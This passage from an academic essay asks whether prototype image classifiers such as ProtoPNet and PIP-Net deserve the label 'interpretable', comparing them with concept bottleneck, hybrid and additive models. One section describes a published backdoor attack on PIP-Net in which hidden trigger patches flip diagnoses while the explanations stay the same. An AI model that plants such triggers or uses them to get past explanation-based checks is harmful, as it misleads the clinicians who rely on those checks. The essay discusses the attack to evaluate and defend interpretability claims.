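7. The network is therefore partially interpretable at best.

The first premise has to mean "only if", and it leaves open how much people must understand. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, whose six authors include two of ProtoPNet's creators, uses a weaker standard, requiring a model to obey constraints that let people understand the model, its predictions or the data "more easily". A ProtoPNet that people understood only slightly better than a plain ResNet would meet that standard.

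But the same survey distinguishes fully interpretable models, whose complete calculations people can understand, from partially interpretable ones, where people understand only some of the calculations, or the predictions but not the model. The survey draws this distinction for tables of data, where it usually prefers full interpretability. For photographs, it recommends other approaches, including networks that compare cases. Applied to ProtoPNet, the distinction would make the network partially interpretable, because nobody understands all the calculations in its backbone. Two of ProtoPNet's creators co-wrote the survey, so they had published the basis for this label three years before Saralajew and colleagues used it.

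The second premise describes the architecture, and no one disputes it. ProtoPNet's creators would probably accept most of the third, since *Interpretable Machine Learning* calls deep neural networks the "quintessential 'black box'". According to one of its captions, a ProtoPNet labels a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because "(the network thinks that)" its head looks like a prototypical one. The words in brackets attribute the judgement of resemblance to the network, and a person may not share it.

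However, tests can show which region or which broad kind of feature affected a similarity score. Pach and colleagues measured how much two networks rely on colour by changing the hues of photographs, and other researchers have traced similarity scores back to particular pixels. These tests can't fully explain why one patch scored 6.5 and another 2.5.

The fourth step is missing a premise. If a network's similarity scores nearly always agreed with what its users see, they could anticipate its matches while knowing nothing about the backbone. An opaque backbone therefore prevents understanding only if closeness in latent space also fails to match visible likeness. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments with noise and compressed photographs provide that premise. Saralajew and colleagues cite the Hoffmann paper, but only as one of several that also question whether these networks are interpretable.

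Adding this premise strengthens the argument against existing networks but also limits it. The conclusion might not apply to a future network whose similarity measure matched human judgments of similarity closely enough, at least for its predictions, even if its backbone were as opaque as ProtoPNet's.

Whether the label is misleading also depends on who reads it. A specialist who knows the weaker definition won't infer from "interpretable" that anyone can follow the backbone, but a hospital manager choosing software might. The evidence for this is indirect. Kim and colleagues found that people believed more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions when they saw its explanations, but they didn't test the effect of the word "interpretable". Researchers could test this directly by telling only half of the participants that the network is interpretable and comparing how much the two groups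 trust it.

The sixth premise's requirement that the head be well designed excludes more networks than the conclusion suggests. PIP-Net's head is not well designed by Saralajew and colleagues' standards, because its weights can make a less similar prototype count for more than a closer one. PIP-Net would then not even qualify as "partially interpretable". Saralajew and colleagues don't say this outright. That verdict would be harsh, since a reader who sees PIP-Net's whole sum can follow it even if the weights are uneven.

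### What Saralajew and colleagues say about their own network

The argument also applies to the deep version of Classification-by-Components (CBC), which has a backbone too. Saralajew and colleagues accept this and claim only that the model is partially interpretable. They add that interpreting its components takes expert knowledge and that users' own assumptions could largely shape the result.

Their abstract says, less carefully, that the deep network resolves "the interpretability shortcomings of other approaches". The new head may resolve the shortcomings of other heads, but the paper's criticism of the backbone still applies. Someone who read only the abstract could form the belief that the paper warns against.

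One of their experiments shows what a person can learn from a partially interpretable network. They compared how the network divides each bird species' weight among the components, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two species have identical divisions. The black-footed albatross differed from the closely related Laysan albatross by 1.1, from the least auklet by 4.4 and from the crested auklet by 5.1. In its standard form, this divergence can't exceed 1, so the figures must be on some other scale, and only their order is informative. The network therefore seems to use similar components for related species. This tells a person something about how the model behaves in general, which an explanation of one prediction could not. But the result would be the same if the components that the albatrosses share detected a texture no birdwatcher would recognise.

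### A model and what people say about it

"Partially interpretable" describes a model, whereas "misleading" describes a claim about a model or an explanation of its output, so either label can apply without the other. A company that sells an opaque network as a black box with 84% accuracy misleads no one if the figure is right. People can also misread a transparent model. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (Sokol and Vogt, 2023) cites a study in which users shown a picture of a decision tree tended to pick the feature at the top as the most important, which is not necessarily correct.

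The labels "interpretable" and "misleading" can also apply at once. It is accurate to say that a ProtoPNet gave a patch a score of 6.499 for a certain prototype and that this added 7.669 points to the total for the red-bellied woodpecker. It may be misleading to say that the network classified the bird as this species because its head looks like the one in the prototype's picture. The choice between these explanations does not change how interpretable the network is.

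Baniecki and Biecek's attack on PIP-Net is an extreme case. They started with networks that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, or bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. They then trained these networks further on copies of the images, adding a small patch (the trigger) to one corner of each copy and giving it the opposite label. An extra loss term kept the latent representation of each altered image close to that of the original, so that the explanation would change as little as possible.

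With the ConvNeXt backbone, the skin-lesion network classified 87.6% of ordinary images correctly before the attack and 87.5% after it. Adding the trigger changed its answer for 91.0% of images. Success rates for this attack ranged from 74.6% to 91.0% across the two tasks and three backbones. In the printed examples, the explanation often highlights ordinary-looking parts of the image instead of the trigger. Inspecting all the prototypes beforehand would not have revealed the attack either, because the images illustrating them contain no triggers.

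The attacker has to control the training, and the attack sometimes failed because the explanation highlighted the trigger. But where it succeeded, the explanation hid the reason for the answer, even though a user could still check every product in PIP-Net's head and find the sum correct.

### "At most explainable, but uninterpretable"

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". They would use prototypes as a post hoc visualisation tool for examining a network, much as researchers analyse a plain ResNet. They see no guarantee of correctness that would justify preferring these networks to black boxes for high-stakes decisions, and they worry that the name creates a false sense of security. That worry is reasonable, since a prototype gives users little assurance if they can't tell what it detects.

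Baniecki and Biecek's verdict that prototype networks are "uninterpretable" is harder to defend. They also argue that one can hardly call a deep learning architecture interpretable by design, because only a particular trained network can look interpretable or not. They compare this with linear models and decision trees, which stop being interpretable when they become too large. By the same reasoning, "uninterpretable" has to be shown for each trained network, and they tested only some.

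Calling prototypes post hoc is also only partly right, because the network uses its similarity scores to make the prediction. Rudin writes that the explanations of such networks "are the actual computations of the model". *This Looks Better than That* (2024) similarly defends ProtoPNet as faithful because people can audit each part of its reasoning as "a visible comparison followed by a simple product and sum of numbers".

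A user can check the product and sum directly, but can see the comparison only indirectly. The user sees two image regions and a number, while the network compared two vectors. The pictures are someone's interpretation of what those vectors represent, and they can be wrong about the location or about which feature mattered. Rudin's defence therefore holds for the scores and weights, but Baniecki and Biecek's description fits the pictures.

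*Interpretable Machine Learning* compares a model's explanation to an estate agent's explanation of a price. An agent who explains the price like a heat map says only that it depends on the roof and the backyard. An interpretable agent points to similar properties that have sold and explains how their roofs and backyards compare with this one's. ProtoPNet is like an agent who shows the client another house and says how much the similarity of the roofs added to the price. The client still doesn't know whether the agent meant the roofs' age, material or slope.

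### Interpretability in degrees

Another defence of the label is that interpretability comes in degrees, so a model need not be fully transparent to deserve it. Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones. Saralajew and colleagues also write that the level of interpretability differs between architectures.

Sokol and Vogt place models on a "spectrum of opaqueness" and add that different observers will place the same model differently. They use the following definition, from earlier work by Sokol and a colleague:

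$$\text{Explainability} = \text{Reasoning}(\text{Transparency} \mid \text{Context})$$

People understand a model when they, or an algorithm working for them, reason about its transparent parts in light of what they know and why they are using it. Transparency is necessary but not enough. For example, a very large decision tree is transparent, but people may need a short rule extracted from it to understand a particular decision.

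Sokol and Vogt don't judge how interpretable prototype networks are, and they deliberately don't recommend a kind of interpretability. On their account, nobody can say whether ProtoPNet is interpretable without first asking for whom and for what purpose.

The fact that interpretability comes in degrees weakens the case for an unqualified "not interpretable" as much as for an unqualified "interpretable". But it doesn't justify dropping the word "partially" when a network is only partially interpretable. Doing so would mislead readers, just as calling a road paved would mislead drivers if only a third of it had asphalt.

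### Some parts of a model

"Partially interpretable" can mean that people understand only some parts of a model, that they understand it only on some inputs, that they can follow only part of each prediction, or that only some people can follow it. Saralajew and colleagues clearly mean that people understand some parts of the model, since they base the label on the final classification step.

A concept bottleneck model is partially interpretable in the same sense. Its backbone produces a latent vector, a second layer turns this into scores for named concepts such as "hooked beak", and a final layer calculates the class from those scores. In the original design, training uses images that people have labelled with the concepts, so researchers can measure how often the network's score for "hooked beak" agrees with a person's label. ProtoPNet has no such labels for its prototypes. Baniecki and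 Biecek recommend considering concept bottleneck models for applications where security matters, partly because they have no projection step to exploit. They acknowledge that nobody had yet tested these models against hidden triggers.

The backbone of such a model is still opaque, so nobody can fully explain why it detected a hooked beak. The named scores can also contain more information than their names suggest, a problem called leakage. Suppose ravens and crows both have black wings, but the network scores "black wings" at 0.95 for ravens and 0.85 for crows. With a weight of 20 for the raven class, this concept adds 19 points for a raven and 17 for a crow. Black wings appear in the explanation for both birds, but the two-point difference helps to separate them, and no one knows what it represents. One way to look for leakage is to replace every score with a yes or no and see how much accuracy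 falls.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* also warns that a network may identify every concept correctly while the neurons meant for one concept carry information about others. The survey describes concept whitening, a method that can completely separate a few chosen concepts but leaves a group of neurons unconstrained to handle the remaining information, so even the layer that people are supposed to understand is only partly understandable.

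Understanding only part of a model can still be useful. The survey gives the example of a mammogram classifier with a prototype that shows text, such as a patient number left on the image. A doctor would see at once that this should not count as evidence of cancer. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* lets domain experts act on such discoveries without waiting for an engineer to retrain the model. It calculates many nearly optimal classification heads in advance, all for the same backbone and prototypes, and lets the expert choose among them. The expert can reject a bad prototype but can't change what a prototype detects, because the backbone stays fixed. The expert can therefore edit almost exactly the part of the model that Saralajew and colleagues consider interpretable.

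### Some inputs

Other systems are readable for only some inputs. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) and *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) combine an interpretable model with a black box. Each input goes to the interpretable model first, and the black box handles only the inputs that this model does not cover. The 2018 paper defines the transparency of such a hybrid on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ as

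$$T = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_\iota|}{|\mathcal{D}|}$$

where $\mathcal{D}_\iota$ contains the inputs that the interpretable model handles. If a hospital's hybrid uses simple rules for 700 of 1,000 patients, its transparency is 0.7. An interpretable model on its own has a transparency of 1, and a black box has 0.

*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) studies the trade-off this creates, since the interpretable model may make more errors. If the rules were right for 85% of the patients they handled and the black box for 90% of the others, the hospital's overall accuracy would be 86.5%. Transparency also doesn't measure which patients go to the black box. If they are the 300 hardest cases, the doctors know which patients those are but get no explanation where they most need one.

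By this measure, ProtoPNet has a transparency of zero, because every photograph passes through the backbone. Its explanations may well make more sense for some photographs than for others, but unlike a hybrid's users, ProtoPNet's users can't tell from the network when they can rely on the explanation.

### A share of each prediction

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, split the prediction instead of the inputs. Their model is for tables of data and has the form

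$$f(x) = \sum_j \pi_j(x_j) + \kappa(x)$$

Each $\pi_j$ is the contribution of a single feature, and $\kappa$ is an opaque remainder that captures how features interact. In Wang and colleagues' example, the model predicts that someone earns \$150,000. A doctorate contributes \$40,000, a degree in computer science \$80,000 and working in California \$20,000. A set of decision trees, which the paper treats as a black box, adds the last \$10,000.

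Training penalises both parts, and a strong enough penalty on the remainder removes it altogether. To measure how interpretable the result is, Wang and colleagues divide the variation that the readable part explains by the variation that the whole model explains:

$$\pi\text{-score} = \frac{R^2(g)}{R^2(f)}$$

Here $g$ is the sum of the readable contributions, and $R^2$ is the proportion of the variation in the data that a model explains. If the readable part explains 72% and the whole model 80%, the score is 0.9. The 57 participants in a survey found the models about as easy to understand as linear ones. Sani, Nabi and colleagues (2020), in *A Semiparametric Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning*, likewise add an "uninterpretable residual piece" to an interpretable model.

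Even when the average is high, the remainder can decide individual cases. Suppose a bank approves a loan when the total is above zero. If an applicant's readable contributions add up to −0.2 and the remainder is +0.3, the bank approves the loan even though the reasons it can list favour refusal. The model's score might still be 0.9. But the bank can see the remainder for every applicant and could have a person review any case where the remainder reverses the decision.

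ProtoPNet has no opaque remainder of this kind. Its whole total consists of weighted similarity scores that a user can print, but each score comes from the backbone. Removing the remainder from Wang and colleagues' model leaves a simpler, usually less accurate model that people can read, whereas ProtoPNet's head has nothing to add up without the backbone. Expressing ProtoPNet's partial interpretability as a percentage of its output would therefore be misleading, because the figure would be 100%.

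### Some people

A model can also be interpretable for one group and not for another. A doctor may easily understand a decision tree that uses creatinine levels, while a patient may not know what creatinine is. Sokol and Vogt point out that repeated exposure also helps, because people learn to treat several pieces of information as one familiar unit. A pathologist who used the same prototype network every day might learn what one of its prototypes usually responds to, if that prototype responds consistently.

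Differences between users only partly explain ProtoPNet's shortcomings. Some users can follow the head or recognise a part of a bird better than others, but the backbone is opaque to all of them. Even ProtoPNet's designers can't fully explain its latent distances, whereas the engineers who built the decision tree could explain the whole tree to the patient.

| Partial in what sense | Comparison model | What people can understand | ProtoPNet |
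|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the model | Concept bottleneck model | The step from named concepts to the class | The step from similarity scores to the class |
| Inputs | Hybrid with a black box | Every prediction made by the simple model | No photograph avoids the backbone |
| Share of a prediction | Additive model with a remainder | The contribution of each feature | No separate readable share |
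| People | Decision tree with medical terms | All of it, for a doctor | The sum for most people, the distances for nobody |

### The last layer of an ordinary network

There is a further problem with basing "partially interpretable" on a readable head. None of the papers discussed here states it in this form, but it follows from how image networks work. An ordinary classifier such as ResNet50 also ends with a weighted sum. Its backbone reduces a photograph to 2,048 numbers, $h_1$ to $h_{2048}$, and the last layer calculates the score of class $c$ as

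$$\text{score}_c = \sum_{j=1}^{2048} w_{c,j}\,h_j + b_c$$

Anyone can print these products and check that they add up to the score. The list is faithful because it is the calculation the network performs. If a readable final sum were enough to call a network partially interpretable, nearly every neural classifier would qualify, and the label would not distinguish prototype networks from the black boxes they are meant to replace.

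*Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), a review, considers prototype classification inherently interpretable because it computes its output as a weighted sum of similarity scores. But ResNet50 also uses a weighted sum, so that can't be the reason. If there is a difference, it must be that similarity to a prototype means something to people, while a learned ResNet50 feature such as $h_{57}$ does not. Sokol and Vogt come close to this objection when they observe that a sparse linear model loses its interpretability if its inputs are complex learned features.

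A better head doesn't give the features meaning. Engineers could train ResNet50's last layer to use only ten features per class, with positive weights that add up to 1. This would produce a short list on a common scale, as Saralajew and colleagues recommend, but nobody could say what the numbers on it mean. Their requirements for a head are still worth meeting, because an uninformative sum can make even meaningful scores hard to use.

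Some recent prototype networks are closer to ordinary networks than their names suggest. Saralajew and colleagues note that PIP-Net and LucidPPN, which compare vectors by dot products and omit projection, in effect use the filters of a convolutional layer as prototypes. Researchers illustrate a PIP-Net prototype by collecting the image patches that activate it most, which they can also do for a neuron in any image network. *Interpretable Machine Learning* reprints an example of a neuron that responds strongly to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings. PIP-Net differs from such a network in its training and in the evidence about its prototypes, rather than in the form of its last step. The training rewards consistent responses to altered versions of a patch, and the evidence is that the prototypes usually activate on the same body part.

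ProtoPNet does somewhat better, because projection gives each prototype an exact match in a real photograph. The user then has at least one known example to start from. But as Baniecki and Biecek's car prototypes showed, a user cannot tell from one picture what other patches must have in common with it.

A useful test would be whether people could supply the numbers that the head adds up. With a concept bottleneck model, a birdwatcher can look at the photograph, enter "yes" for "hooked beak" and let the head calculate the class. Users can already correct such models by changing a concept, although leakage may lower accuracy when a plain yes replaces the score that the head was trained on. With PIP-Net, a person could study a prototype's ten example patches and judge whether it is present, since its scores run from 0 to 1. With ProtoPNet, nobody could look at two patches and arrive at 6.499,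 but people might be able to rank several patches in the right order. With ResNet50, people would have no basis for estimating the numbers.

If the head usually reached the same class from people's entries as from the network's own scores, people would understand the scores roughly as the network uses them. "Partially interpretable" would then describe a property that not every network has. The closest existing evidence is modest. In Davoodi and colleagues' study, people judged ProtoPNet's matches similar only somewhat more often than image segments that an ordinary network represents similarly.

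### What a label has to state

"Interpretable" without a qualifier is fair for a shallow CBC or a short decision tree if the intended users can follow it. For a deep prototype network, it is fair only among readers who share a definition as weak as "more easily understood". "Partially interpretable" is fair if the writer names the interpretable part and has evidence that its quantities mean something to users. Without such evidence, the label is no more informative for ProtoPNet than for ResNet50.

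"Misleading" is fair for a statement or picture that is likely to give its audience a false belief, so a critic has to identify the statement or picture and its audience. "Not interpretable" is fair if it means that people don't understand the model as a whole, but it goes too far if it implies that the similarity scores have no role in the decision.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* holds that interpretable models don't necessarily create trust but let users decide whether to trust them. For that decision, users need to know which part of the model they can understand, whether people like them have understood it, and on which inputs. They also need to know how anyone found out, since a few well-chosen pictures are very different evidence from a test with people. A label for the ProtoPNet in Davoodi and colleagues' study could read:

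> This network is partially interpretable because you can check how it adds up its similarity scores, but not how it arrives at them. Online workers who were shown its ten leading prototypes and their scores identified the network's choice in 96% of cases. That test used only photographs for which those ten prototypes were enough to determine the class. Workers judged 40% of the matched image regions similar. The tests used photographs of birds, cars and animals. In other ProtoPNets, barely visible image compression changed the scores sharply. No one has tested whether experts understand this network.
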